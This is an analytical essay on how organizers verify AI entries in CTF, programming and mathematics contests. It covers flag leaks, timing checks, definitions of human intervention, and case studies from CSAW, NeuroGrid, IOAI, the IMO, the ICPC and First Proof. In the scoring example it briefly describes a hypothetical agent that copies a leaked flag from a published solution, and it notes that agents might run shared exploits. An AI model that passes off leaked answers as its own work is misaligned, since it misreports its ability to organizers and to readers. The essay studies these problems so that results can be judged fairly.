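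The larger weakness of separate flags is that a team can share its exploit instead, and the recipient can run it to get a valid flag of its own. The post on gynvael.coldwind.pl predicts that cheaters will switch to exploits once they notice that flags differ, and suggests this is one reason so few events use the method. An agent could also run a shared exploit without intending to cheat. Separate flags would have made the copied flags in CTFusion's web-search experiment worthless, but an agent that had found a full write-up could still have followed it.

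Attack-and-defense contests also limit copying by making flags expire. In the 2026 CyberChallenge.IT contest, which Kosovo Team 4 (2026) describes from the competitors' side, each flag was valid for ten minutes. But a leaked exploit keeps working until the other teams patch their servers.

Comparing submission times catches only people who submit copied flags quickly. At picoCTF, about a third of the flags shared within schools were submitted within 20 minutes of the original, another third within a day, and the rest later. Close timing is also weaker evidence of copying when the competitors are AI agents, because two teams that start the same model as soon as the event opens may solve the same easy tasks almost simultaneously without any contact.

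Teams can defeat time checks by waiting to submit flags. *CTFs and AI* (2026), a set of notes from an organizer of the Ph0wn CTF, makes this objection to banning teams for quick solves. Some events therefore forbid teams to hold flags back. RITSEC did so in 2026, according to sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), while Crimson Defense, a student group, only discourages it in its CTF rules. Organizers can rarely see when a team found a flag, so such a rule mainly takes away a team's excuse for waiting. An agent's trace shows the delay if its timestamps are reliable.

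Rules about publication also rely on goodwill. Crimson Defense allows write-ups only after the close, and THEM?!CTF's CTFtime listing (2026) forbids sharing even the slightest hint. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* concedes that a determined team can get around bans on flag sharing and outside help. Organizers can replace a flag that becomes public, but they may have to cancel a task if its exploit does. Longer events leave more time for leaks. picoCTF still ran for ten days in 2026, and Kearns and colleagues counted 2,978 teams.

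Restricting the network works better for an agent than for human competitors, who can switch to mobile data on their phones. An operator can route all of the agent's traffic through a filter that allows only the event's servers and approved software downloads, and log it. The filter blocks public write-ups, but a teammate can still type in a hint, and the agent can still find an exploit that another team left on the event's server.

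### Reporting a score as a range

An operator who knows when a public leak occurred can separate the solves the leak could have affected from the rest. The following example is hypothetical.

An agent with web access enters a 48-hour CTF and solves 20 of 30 tasks. Afterwards, the organizers discover that a player published solutions to six tasks at hour 30. The agent had solved 14 tasks by then, including two of those six. It solved six more after hour 30, including the other four with published solutions.

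| What the operator checks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the time of the leak | 14 | 20 |
| Which tasks the leak covered | 16 | 20 |
| The traces of the four affected solves | 17 | 19 |

Judged by time alone, all six later solves are in doubt. Two of them are on tasks with no known leak, so the lowest possible score rises to 16. The operator then reads the traces of the other four. In one, the agent opened the published solution and copied the flag, which lowers the highest possible score to 19. In another, a complete record shows that the agent contacted only its own copy of the task's server, which raises the lowest possible score to 17. In the last two, the agent ran searches that could have returned the solution, and the operator cannot tell from the traces whether the agent used it. The result is 17 to 19 of 30 tasks, or 57% to 63%.

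The range accounts for only the known public leak. An earlier leak that nobody noticed, or a private one, could make even the lowest score too high. The lowest score could also underestimate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the doubtful tasks without help. Tasks solved late tend to be harder, so leaving them out removes some of the most informative results.

The agent's rank needs a separate correction, since human teams may have copied the published solutions too. The operator can take the rank from the scoreboard at hour 30, before anyone could have used the solutions. But an early snapshot favors a fast agent over people who are still working, as it would have favored CAI at Cyber Apocalypse.

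## What counts as human intervention

Every AI entry needs people to write the scaffold, pay for the model and start the program. Claiming that an entry worked alone therefore requires separating the human work of building the agent from the human work of solving the tasks.

The clearest dividing line is the start of the event, because nobody on the team has seen the tasks before then. Human intervention is anything a person does after the start that can change what the entry submits. An entry is autonomous if it involves no human intervention beyond what the event's rules expressly allow. People can watch an agent's output without intervening, provided they don't act on it.

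Autonomy in this sense describes a particular run at a particular event, whereas makers of security software more often use the word to describe a product. *CAI Fluency* (2025) describes a scale, adapted from self-driving cars, that goes from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). A Level 4 system can handle a whole security assessment with minimal human intervention but still requires human oversight. In mid-2025, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who proposed the scale, placed most real systems in the middle of it. Such a rating doesn't show how much a person intervened during a contest, since someone can leave a mediocre agent alone or repeatedly correct an excellent one.

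Under this definition, autonomy also depends on the event's rules. An entry that received hints still counts as autonomous if the event allows them. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of autonomy unless it comes with a list of what people did.

### Effort, selection and information

| What a person does | When | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the agent and writes general prompts | Before the start | General knowledge, but nothing about the unseen tasks |
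| Launches the agent | At the start | Nothing beyond the run itself |
| Restarts it after a crash | During the event | Effort |
| Chooses which task gets which model | During the event | Selection |
| Tells an agent that has given up to continue | During the event | Effort, plus selection if the person decides which agents to encourage |
| Changes prompts or code | During the event | Anything from effort to information |
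| Suggests an approach | During the event | Information |
| Solves the task | During the event | The solution |

Human intervention can take the form of effort, selection or information. Effort means more time, computing or attempts. Selection means deciding where the effort goes or which result to submit. Information means anything that narrows the search for the solution.

One way to distinguish kinds of human intervention is to ask whether a simple script written before the event could replace the person. The script could restart a crashed agent or tell a stopped one to continue without knowing anything about the task. It could also send cryptography tasks to one model and web tasks to another, if its author knew the models' strengths. It could not suggest the right approach to a task its author had never seen.

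The number of copies of an AI system launched at the start is part of the computing budget. In AI vs. Humans, Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once on different tasks, which made the entry faster without anyone helping it. It is an intervention if someone adds copies halfway through, after seeing which tasks remain.

Restarting a crashed agent only restores the attempt it lost. But a person who also restarts runs that are going badly gives the agent extra attempts. An agent that solves a task in 30% of independent attempts will solve it 51% of the time with two attempts and 76% with four.

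Telling an agent to continue reveals almost nothing in a CTF, because the agent can already assume that the task should have a solution and the server reports whether a flag is correct. The same message can reveal more in a mathematics contest. If a model has finished a proof and its operator tells it to keep going, the model can infer that the operator has found a flaw.

Changes to prompts or code are the hardest to classify. Repairing the tool that submits flags gives the system no information about any solution, but adding a line to the prompt about how this event's authors like to hide flags gives it information about every task still open. A single edit can affect more solves than a dozen hints, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of their effect.

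### Why selection raises scores

Suppose an event has ten cryptography tasks and ten web tasks. Model A solves 80% of the cryptography tasks it attempts and 20% of the web tasks, and model B's rates are the reverse. An operator who assigns one model to each task at random can expect ten solves. An operator who gives all the cryptography tasks to A and all the web tasks to B can expect 16. The six extra solves come from the operator's knowledge of which model suits which task, not from better models or information about the solutions.

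An operator who reassigns tasks by hand because of what they saw in the first few hours of the competition is intervening, but if they had known to assign the tasks that way before the start and written it into the scaffold, it would count as design.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have automated one form of selection in the CAI software. CAI estimates its main model's uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces and from the model's own confidence about the task. When the uncertainty crosses a threshold, a second model takes over for a few steps. If a person made the same switches by hand, the score might be the same, but it would no longer show what the software can do unattended.

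Organizers can also reward or penalize teams for their choice of model. According to AI Village's *HalCTF Player Preview*, HalCTF gives a bonus to agents that use small models and a penalty to those that use large ones, so a team gains less by picking the strongest model.

Choosing among a model's finished answers matters less in a CTF, because the server identifies the correct flag. Nobody checks proofs this way during a mathematics contest, so a person who reads ten proofs by a model and submits the best has to judge which are sound, and that judgement adds information about the solution.

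### What a few hints are worth

Tang and colleagues measured the effect of occasional human help at their campus CTF. The best agent, a proprietary system running Claude Sonnet 4.5, had solved 12 of the 17 tasks by itself. They asked its developers to have it retry the five unsolved tasks while a person watched and stepped in when it seemed useful. The agent solved two more, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 points and its hypothetical rank from second to first.

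One of the two was a reverse engineering task, a program with a graphical window that revealed the flag when the user typed the right password. The agent tried to run the program on a machine without a display, and spent its whole budget trying to make it start. On the second attempt, a person experienced in reverse engineering intervened three times:

1. The person told the agent to stop trying to run the program and to analyze its code instead.
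2. A firewall had blocked the download of `rockyou.txt`, a file of common passwords, so the person supplied it.
3. Once the agent had checked how the program decrypted the flag, the person told it to look more widely through the code. It then found the thousands of random-number calls it had to reproduce.

Tang and colleagues call all three interventions lightweight, and the agent did most of the work. But the first and third gave it information about where to look, while the second only supplied a standard file that the agent had already tried to get.

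The experiment had no control in which the agent retried the five tasks without help, so some of the gain might have come from the second attempt alone. This seems unlikely for the reverse engineering task, because the machine would still have had no display.

Human involvement can also make an AI perform worse. The human teams in the same contest had an AI assistant, and Tang and colleagues found that poor prompts and missing context often limited the teams more than the model's reasoning did. The best agents, working alone, beat most of those teams. A rule against intervention therefore prevents an unfair advantage and also lets readers attribute the result, good or bad, to the software.

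### Autonomy levels at CSAW

CSAW's organizers decided to classify human involvement instead of banning it. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, define three levels of autonomy:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** people work with the model in conversation, edit prompts and run tools themselves, though the flag must still come out of work with the model.
- **Autonomous framework:** the agent decides every next step. People may start, stop or monitor it, but they may not edit prompts or type commands while it is solving a task.
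- **Hybrid:** an agent does part of the work, and people step in selectively to get it past obstacles. The team has to document each handoff.

In the 2025 standard track, teams had ten days for 16 tasks and could choose a different level for each task. Of the 75 registered teams, 22 made valid submissions. On average, the 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved 2.7 tasks, the two autonomous teams solved 5.5, and the three hybrid teams solved 7.7.

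These averages don't show that autonomy raises scores. Teams chose their own level of autonomy, and those able to build an agent probably had more experience already, as Xi and colleagues point out. The groups are also tiny. In web tasks, the autonomous teams had a success rate of 50% and the hybrid teams 33%, but each group had only three solves. In reverse engineering, the autonomous teams had no solves and the hybrid teams had four. That fits the reverse engineering case at the campus CTF, but five teams are too few to confirm it.

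The human-in-the-loop label also covers very different amounts of human thinking. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify 48 conversations from these teams. In 29, the team's model led the work, and the person mainly asked for the next step or the complete solution, usually in fewer than two rounds of conversation. Two human reviewers checked 15 classifications and agreed with 12.

CSAW had a practical reason to distinguish the levels carefully, because autonomous or customized frameworks with detailed records could earn up to 25% in bonus credit, even without solving anything. One supposedly autonomous run on a task called "lost pyramid" began with a prompt that named both weaknesses in the target website, which were a way to make the site run a visitor's input as code and a flaw in how it checked login tokens. The prompt also explained how to use the site's key. The agent carried out the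 attack, but Xi and colleagues ruled the run invalid for their analysis of agent behavior because nobody could tell what the agent would have discovered alone. They treat such runs as invalid even when they end with the correct flag.

CSAW needed a different rule for its separate agent contest because the tasks were public and teams had months to work on them. A team could watch its agent fail, improve the prompt and run it again. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) therefore bars human involvement "during execution" and lets teams tailor prompts to a whole category of tasks, but not to a single task. The ban begins at the start of each run, so teams can apply general lessons from earlier failures before the next one.

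The penalties are uneven. A solve does not count if the prompt contained a human player's solution, but a final solution that doesn't come from the AI loses only 10% of the task's score. The second penalty seems lenient, since the human may have contributed more in that case.

### Bans and penalties at IOAI and IN-CYPHER

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for students, added a separate track for AI models in August 2026. On each of two days, every model had six hours for three problems. Under the IOAI rules, "Humans may only initiate the run." People may not solve the problems or correct, debug, edit or improve the model's answers during the run, and the model must submit its answers itself. But people may watch its output, and they may restart backend services if the connection to the model fails.

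This exception lets people do work to keep the run going but not give the model information. It can still be misused, because the person who decides whether a service has failed can also see how well the run is going. Restarting the service so that the same run can resume is harmless, but starting the run over gives the model another attempt. The wording would be tighter if it required the run to continue from where it stopped.

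Human work before the start is still allowed, but entrants must declare it. Required disclosures include human-written prompts and scaffolding, internet access, private tools and the use of several agents. IOAI also limits selection by requiring organizations to register each model in advance, with a maximum of three. Within a run, a model can make up to 50 submissions per problem, so choosing among its own answers is part of the test for everyone.

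At the IN-CYPHER hackathon in Singapore in September 2026, fifteen student teams built agents that then had to work through a CTF by themselves from 10:30 to 16:00. The organizers published two versions of the rule on human intervention. Imperial College London's *IN-CYPHER Hackathon* states that "no human intervention is allowed", while under the college's schedule any human intervention during the run "is penalised".

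A ban invalidates the result of any team that helps its agent, whereas a penalty lets a team help whenever it expects the extra points to exceed the penalty, and a reader of the final score can't tell whether it did. Imperial also explains that teams placed higher the more their agents solved without human help, which suggests a third method, ranking teams only by their unaided solves. None of these methods distinguishes a restart after a crash from a hint, although the hint affects the result far more.

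The hackathon also had an online build week, when teams tested their agents "against the live challenges". If any of those challenges were reused in the final, a team could have written the solution into its prompt beforehand without breaking any rule about the run.

### NeuroGrid's two tracks

The AI and human-only tracks of Hack The Box's NeuroGrid CTF ran for 72 hours in November 2025, with tasks in nine fields and at four difficulty levels. *Neurogrid CTF*, by diemoeve, gives an insider's account of the human-only track, including four tasks, also given to AI teams, about attacking AI systems.

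Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives these results:

| | AI teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted at least one task | 120 | 958 |
| Completed at least one task | 87 | 441 |
| Completed at least one, as a share of those that attempted | 72.5% | 46.0% |
| Most tasks solved by one team, of 36 | 32 | 36 |

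Hack The Box reports 73.3% for the AI teams, which would be 88 of 120 rather than 87. Among teams that completed at least one task, the average AI team solved 27% of the tasks and the average human team 16%.

The headline figure, that AI teams had 3.2 times the human solve rate, comes from a different calculation. Hack The Box divided the AI solve rate by the human one for each task and then averaged the 36 ratios. A task that very few people solved can have a very high ratio, and the average gives it the same weight as any other task. On the very easy tasks, for example, the AI solve rate was 42.6% and the human rate was 19.1%, a ratio of 2.2, while the average of the per-task ratios was 2.4. The AI advantage shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of each track. Three of the tasks were not solved by any AI team.

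The AI teams reached the platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside software. It let an agent start the server for a task and submit a flag. This fixed interface gives every agent the same means of access, but it does not prevent people from helping. b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0 present it as a tool for AI "copilots", which assist a person, as well as for autonomous agents. *Integrating AI tools into cyber team assessments* (b3rt0ll0, 2025) explains that players can connect their favorite AI tools by generating a personal token. A person may therefore have found a flag that a program submitted through MCP.

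Accounts of the event differ on how much people were involved. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose system CAI won the AI track with 41 of 45 flags, call the event the ultimate test of "autonomous hacking capabilities". Earlier in the same paper, they write that CAI completes entire CTFs automatically "with humans teleoperating" through its human-in-the-loop features. Hack The Box reports that the AI teams worked with "human-in-the-loop oversight", and its March 2026 press release says they "often" worked this way. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* also mentions human oversight, and a later article on the site calls the entrants "AI-augmented teams".

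These descriptions can all be accurate. An agent may work alone for hours while its operator looks in occasionally, and "often" implies that some teams did not intervene at all. But nobody has published how many of the 120 teams intervened, or how much. The completion rates therefore measure the combined work of people and agents, in unknown proportions. If the press release's claim that "Human-AI Hybrid Models Win" means that they beat agents working alone, the rates can't support it, because NeuroGrid had no separate group of unassisted agents for comparison.

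### The BoxPwnr entry

The fifth-placed AI entry shows how much one team's practice could vary within a single event. 0ca, in *Neurogrid CTF*, reports that the agent BoxPwnr won 38 of 45 flags "without any manual intervention". The same write-up lists 30 tasks with at least one flag, in five phases:

| Phase | Software and model | Tasks | What 0ca did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoxPwnr with Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | Spread all 36 tasks over six machines and launched the runs |
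| 2 | BoxPwnr with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | Launched runs with stronger models |
| 3 | Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | Worked with the model interactively |
| 4 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | Watched, and encouraged the agent when it gave up |
| 5 | Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | 4 | Watched, and encouraged the agent when it gave up |

0ca calls the human role "purely supervisory" because it consisted of launching agents, noticing when they stopped and encouraging them to try new approaches. But the write-up's heading for the third phase is "Human-in-the-Loop with Cursor", and 0ca describes that phase as "a more interactive approach".

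By CSAW's standards, the 18 tasks from the first two phases would count as autonomous, since that level allows people to start and stop runs. Solves in which 0ca encouraged Claude Code or Codex would be hybrid, because the agent received a new prompt mid-task. The five Cursor solves would be hybrid or human-in-the-loop. CSAW also gives no points without a record of the work, and two traces are missing, one from phase 2 and one from phase 3. That leaves 28 eligible tasks, 17 of them autonomous.

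IOAI's rule would exclude the encouragement and the interactive phase. Even phase 2 would be a problem, because 0ca switched models during the event. IOAI registers entries by model and allows three per organization, but 0ca used four models. Only the eight solves from phase 1 clearly fit the rule.

The result at IN-CYPHER would depend on which version of the rule the organizers applied. The ban would disqualify the entry, the penalty would lower its score, and a ranking by unaided solves would credit it with up to 18 tasks. At NeuroGrid, Hack The Box ranked the entry fifth and later said that the AI teams worked with human oversight. Nothing suggests that 0ca broke a rule or had more freedom than the other AI teams.

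0ca's own description is defensible. 0ca says that no task was solved by hand, and if "manual intervention" means finding a solution oneself, the claim may well hold for every phase. A script could also have done much of the supervision, such as running a free model first and paid models on whatever remained, or sending "try something else" to an agent that stopped. 0ca plans to run all the tools in parallel from the beginning of a future event, which would remove many of these decisions. The human choices may even have lowered the score, since 0ca did not expect language models to solve hard tasks and tried Codex only on the last day, when it solved two hard and two medium ones.

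The interactive phase is difficult to judge because a person working back and forth with a model can easily suggest where to look, even without solving anything manually. Four of the five Cursor sessions are public, so readers can check whether 0ca's messages in those sessions contained hints. They can also check the encouragement, which is harmless if it amounted to "keep trying" but much less so if it named an approach. 0ca made the entry easier to judge than most by publishing those sessions and labeling the phase openly. By comparison, CAI's makers describe their NeuroGrid win in points and hours, without a task-by-task account of when people stepped in.

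"Without any manual intervention" is still too broad a summary. Of the 30 solves, 18 came from runs that 0ca only launched, seven from agents that 0ca watched and sometimes encouraged, and five from interactive work. The credit for the software also needs correcting, because BoxPwnr itself produced only the first 18. The other 12 came from Cursor, Claude Code and Codex.

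## When organizers grade the answers but do not see the process

Readers can examine the BoxPwnr score in detail because 0ca published most of the sessions behind it. At mathematics contests, outsiders usually see only the finished proofs and the developer's description of how its system produced them. An organizer who grades such an entry can certify that the answers are correct. To certify the process, someone has to establish that the system produced those answers in the stated time, with the stated tools and without human help.

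The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school students, grades its human contestants' answers and supervises how they produce them. For AI entries, it has publicly vouched only for the answers.

### How the IMO certifies a student's score

Students take two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), students must work independently in an exam room and may bring only writing and drawing instruments. The chief invigilator reports on the conduct of the exams to the Jury, a body of national team leaders, which must approve the report.

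Grading is a separate procedure called coordination. A student's team leader and the organizers' graders, known as coordinators, assess each solution independently against a marking scheme and then meet to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the case goes to the person in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the Jury.

The marking scheme takes a lot of work because the coordinators write it before they see any student's paper. vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, reports that the coordinators of one 2025 problem spent a long time arguing about a deduction that probably no student used, and were less prepared for some of the mistakes that students did make. The details of the scheme mainly affect incomplete solutions, since a complete and correct proof earns seven points under any sensible scheme.

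### Two scores of 35 in 2025

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35, the minimum for a gold medal that year. Both had solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Five students had perfect scores, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* reports that only Google had officially entered. In Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) write that IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. IMO president Gregor Dolinar publicly confirmed the score. A note at the end of the announcement says that the IMO's review does not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model".

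OpenAI ran its own test of an experimental model and chose three former IMO medalists as graders. According to OpenAI, quoted in the blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the three graded each proof independently and settled the scores by unanimous agreement.

| | Students | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | Team leaders and IMO coordinators | IMO coordinators | Three former medalists whom OpenAI chose |
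| Time limit | 4.5 hours per paper | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours per paper |
| Aids | Writing and drawing instruments | General hints and a collection of solved problems | No tools or internet |
| Who vouches for the conditions | The chief invigilator | Google | OpenAI |

OpenAI's choice of graders matters little here because the company published its proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined both companies' solutions and concluded that the two models had solved the five problems without logical gaps, so the correctness of the answers is well established.

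The process is much less clear. Google gave its model extra training on mathematical reasoning, put general tips for IMO problems into its instructions and let it explore several solutions in parallel. These are design choices, so they don't count as human intervention. Google also gave the model "access to a curated corpus" of good solutions to mathematics problems. If the model could consult this collection while it worked, that would be similar to letting a contestant use a textbook during the exam. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's model used no tools and did not retrieve documents. Neither announcement states how much computing power the model used or mentions an outside observer.

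In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods. He included the amount of computing, "whether there was any human involvement" and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

### Laptops at the dinner

The grading was partly improvised. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer who helped with problem setting and grading, reports that employees of an unnamed AI company brought laptops to graders at dinner just after the closing ceremony and asked them to grade its model's solutions "then and there".

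The volunteer calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of graders is very different from using a channel that all the responsible officials have endorsed. This is hard to reconcile with Dolinar's confirmation of Google's score, unless the volunteer's objection is that Google's solutions did not go through full coordination. An AI entry has no team leader to argue its case, and the Jury does not approve its score. The difference is small for five complete proofs, but if either model had produced half a solution to the sixth problem, an improvised score of two or three points would have meant very little.

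Joseph Myers, who writes versions of IMO problems for the proof-checking language Lean, anticipated this problem. In June, in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Myers argued that AI scores are properly comparable with human ones only if graders use the same marking schemes for both. Because the IMO does not publish its schemes, Myers argued, developers should already have been asking the organizers to have coordinators grade AI solutions after the students' papers.

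The companies also disagreed about when they were allowed to announce. OpenAI posted its result on 19 July, after the closing ceremony. Brown said an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until the ceremony was over. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's decision, reported that the companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed at a meeting on 16 July to wait until at least 28 July. Google announced on 21 July. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said the board had originally asked all laboratories to wait until the results had been independently verified and the students had received the recognition they deserved, and had then given Google permission to publish.

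These accounts are compatible because OpenAI had not joined the official arrangement. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to take part in a formal version of the contest, using Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, an option Brown said nobody had offered it.

Most of the argument was about courtesy to the students, but the rush to announce also affected the checking. *IMO 2025* attributes the laptops at dinner to the first company's early announcement. The post calls for tests under published conditions set by an arbiter outside the AI companies, which would remove some of the reward for being first.

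### How much the conditions can change a score

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medalist, compared an AI developer to a team leader who changes the exam conditions for the students. The leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use the internet. The leader might also let all six students work together, nudge them toward promising approaches, or submit only the best of their six solutions. Although the students would still write every proof, Tao argued that a team that would struggle to win bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold under some of these changes.

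Tao's last example is a team that does badly and withdraws without anyone hearing about it. Suppose 20 developers each have a 10% chance of a gold-level score, and only the successful ones publish. The chance that at least one will announce gold is 88%, even though on average 18 of the 20 will fail.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts these objections but doubts that they matter much. Nearly all high school students would still score zero with most of this help, so a model that gets 35 points is clearly good at olympiad mathematics. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the result was meaningless, but it doesn't answer more specific questions, such as which company's model is better or what a model can do unaided.

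Tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same six problems show how large the effect can be. MathArena had the model write 32 drafts and pick the best, and repeated this four times per problem. According to Epoch AI, Gemini fully solved one problem and earned significant partial credit on two more. Huang and Yang used the same model in a pipeline that made it check and revise its own proofs. They reported a gold-level result without additional training in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*.

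In an early version of that pipeline, the prompt also suggested induction for the first problem and analytic geometry for the second. Someone had to choose those methods after seeing the problems, so the hints added information as well as effort. A coordinator who received only the finished proofs could not have detected the hints.

### The perfect scores of 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies announced full marks for their AI systems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports a score of 42 for dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu). Huawei announced the same score for Celia. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

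Xiaohongshu said that it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading and that its score was the first perfect one by a language model under the official judging process. AFP cites Huawei as the source for Huawei's score and does not say who graded it.

The conditions sound stricter than in 2025. AFP reports that companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu added that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited". But this is a competitor's description of a rule, not evidence that anyone enforced it. Neither article mentions an observer, machines controlled by the organizers or an inspection of the model's records.

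The IMO's published regulations do not settle the matter either, since neither the general regulations nor the annual ones for 2026 contain a clause on AI entries. The Jury approves the scores of contestants, who must be school students under 20, so an AI score cannot be an official IMO result in the same sense. The closest provision allows deputy leaders and some observers to take the exam, under conditions set by the host country, without counting as participants. The organizers may have made a separate agreement with the AI companies, as Xiaohongshu's account suggests, but the regulations set no terms for one.

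Withholding the problems until the students had finished protected the students but made leaks to the AI entries easier. The regulations keep the problems confidential only until the end of the contest, and solutions soon appear online. Whether the models had internet access is therefore very important, but neither article covers this. IOAI's rules instead give registered AI developers the tasks at the start of the students' rounds, which leaves less time for solutions to appear.

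Other tests give some reason to find Xiaohongshu's and Huawei's scores plausible. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. These tests took place after the problems were public, and AFP names no grader for them. Still, if several models could score 42 points, Xiaohongshu and Huawei would have had little need to help theirs.

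Xiaohongshu's model was still in beta when the company announced the score. Chen said the company planned to release it openly "in the near future". A release would let others test the model, but they would still need evidence that the released version was the one that competed.

### A mechanical judge at the ICPC

Grading is simpler at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). University teams of three get five hours and one computer to write programs that solve a set of problems. Software runs each program on hidden test data and accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to find graders or assign partial credit.

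OpenAI reported solving all 12 problems at the World Finals in Baku in September 2025, and Google DeepMind reported solving 10. The best student team solved 11. OpenAI said it had competed in an on-site AI track with the same five-hour limit, and that the contest's system had judged its programs at the same time as the students'. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model decided which to submit. The models solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth.

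Google said a version of its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model competed remotely under the organizers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. It solved one problem that no student team solved.

The programming contest certified more than the IMO did in 2025, because the same judge tested human and AI programs and the time limit ruled out waiting for published solutions. A person secretly helping the model would also have had to work at contest speed.

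A judging system that receives only a program, like a CTF server that receives only a flag, has no record of how the answer was produced. The program doesn't show whether a person suggested the algorithm or how many computers the model used, whereas each student team shared one computer. OpenAI says that a model selected the submissions, but the accepted programs alone don't show whether a model or an engineer chose them.

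### Research problems in First Proof

First Proof tested AI systems on research questions instead of contest problems. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, published ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already proved the answers but had not published the proofs. They posted the proofs in encrypted form and unlocked them about a week later. Under their definition, an AI had answered a question only if it produced the proof autonomously, without people supplying mathematical ideas or isolating the core of the problem.

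The organizers did not run the models or watch anyone else do so. Developers and amateurs could try the questions wherever they liked, so the organizers had to rely on them to be honest about whether their systems had met the definition of autonomy.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and at first believed that six of its answers were probably correct. It later accepted that one of them was wrong, leaving five. The company disclosed what it called limited human supervision:

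- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them.
- They passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts.

This useful disclosure makes it difficult to call the five solves autonomous. The requests for clarification and the choice of the best attempt could both have added information. Without a breakdown by problem, readers can't tell how many of the solves, if any, depended on that help.

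Google DeepMind presented the results of its research agent, Aletheia, as autonomous. Most of the experts who assessed them accepted six of the ten solutions, though they disagreed about one of the six. Even certifying the answers is difficult at this level, because there is no marking scheme for the proofs, few people can check them, and experts may read a plausible solution for several days before anyone finds the error.

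### What a correct proof settles

One response to all these doubts is that the process doesn't matter, because a proof is valid whoever wrote it and anyone with the necessary knowledge can check it. According to Particle News' *Google and OpenAI claim unofficial gold at math olympiad prompting benchmarking debate*, Dolinar made the same point about authorship while stressing that the IMO is not an AI benchmark.

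Proof-checking software makes the argument stronger. Riehl imagines receiving a proof from a stranger in Erode, the Indian city where the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was born. Checking it by hand could take hours. If the stranger had written it for a proof assistant such as Lean, the software could check every step, whether the author was a genius, a fraud or a machine, and Riehl would only need to understand the statement of the theorem.

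Organizers can judge whether a proof is correct without seeing how it was produced. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) describes an AI solution to a problem that Paul Erdős had posed eight decades earlier, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The solution would be just as correct if a mathematician had coached the AI for weeks.

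The argument fails when the claim is about the AI. Suppose an operator copies six published solutions into a file and submits it under a model's name. The proofs are flawless, so an honest grader awards 42 points. The model would get this score even if it could not solve a single problem.

Less extreme cases are more common. Four mathematicians spent a few months using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by repeatedly modifying programs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it made small improvements on 23 of the 67 problems they tried. The mathematicians learned to write better prompts as they worked, and found that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help. The 23 improvements are valid regardless of how the system was prompted, but the success rate reflects the users' experience as well as AlphaEvolve's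 ability.

Formal checking doesn't remove human help either. Experts had to translate the 2024 IMO problems into formal languages before Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 could attempt them. A translation can make a problem easier, especially if the problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. If the translator writes the correct answer into the formal statement, the system only has to prove it. Five of the six problems in 2025 asked for an answer as well as a proof. Myers therefore argued on the Lean community's chat that developers who report formal results should use the same formal version of the problems.

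Finished answers sometimes contain clues about how they were produced. In 2025, both companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step in the first problem that a human solution covers in a sentence, and OpenAI's proofs read like rough notes, which suggests that the models wrote the proofs themselves. The failure on the sixth problem is also weak evidence against outright copying, since someone copying published solutions could have included that one too, but a perfect score would not provide this evidence.

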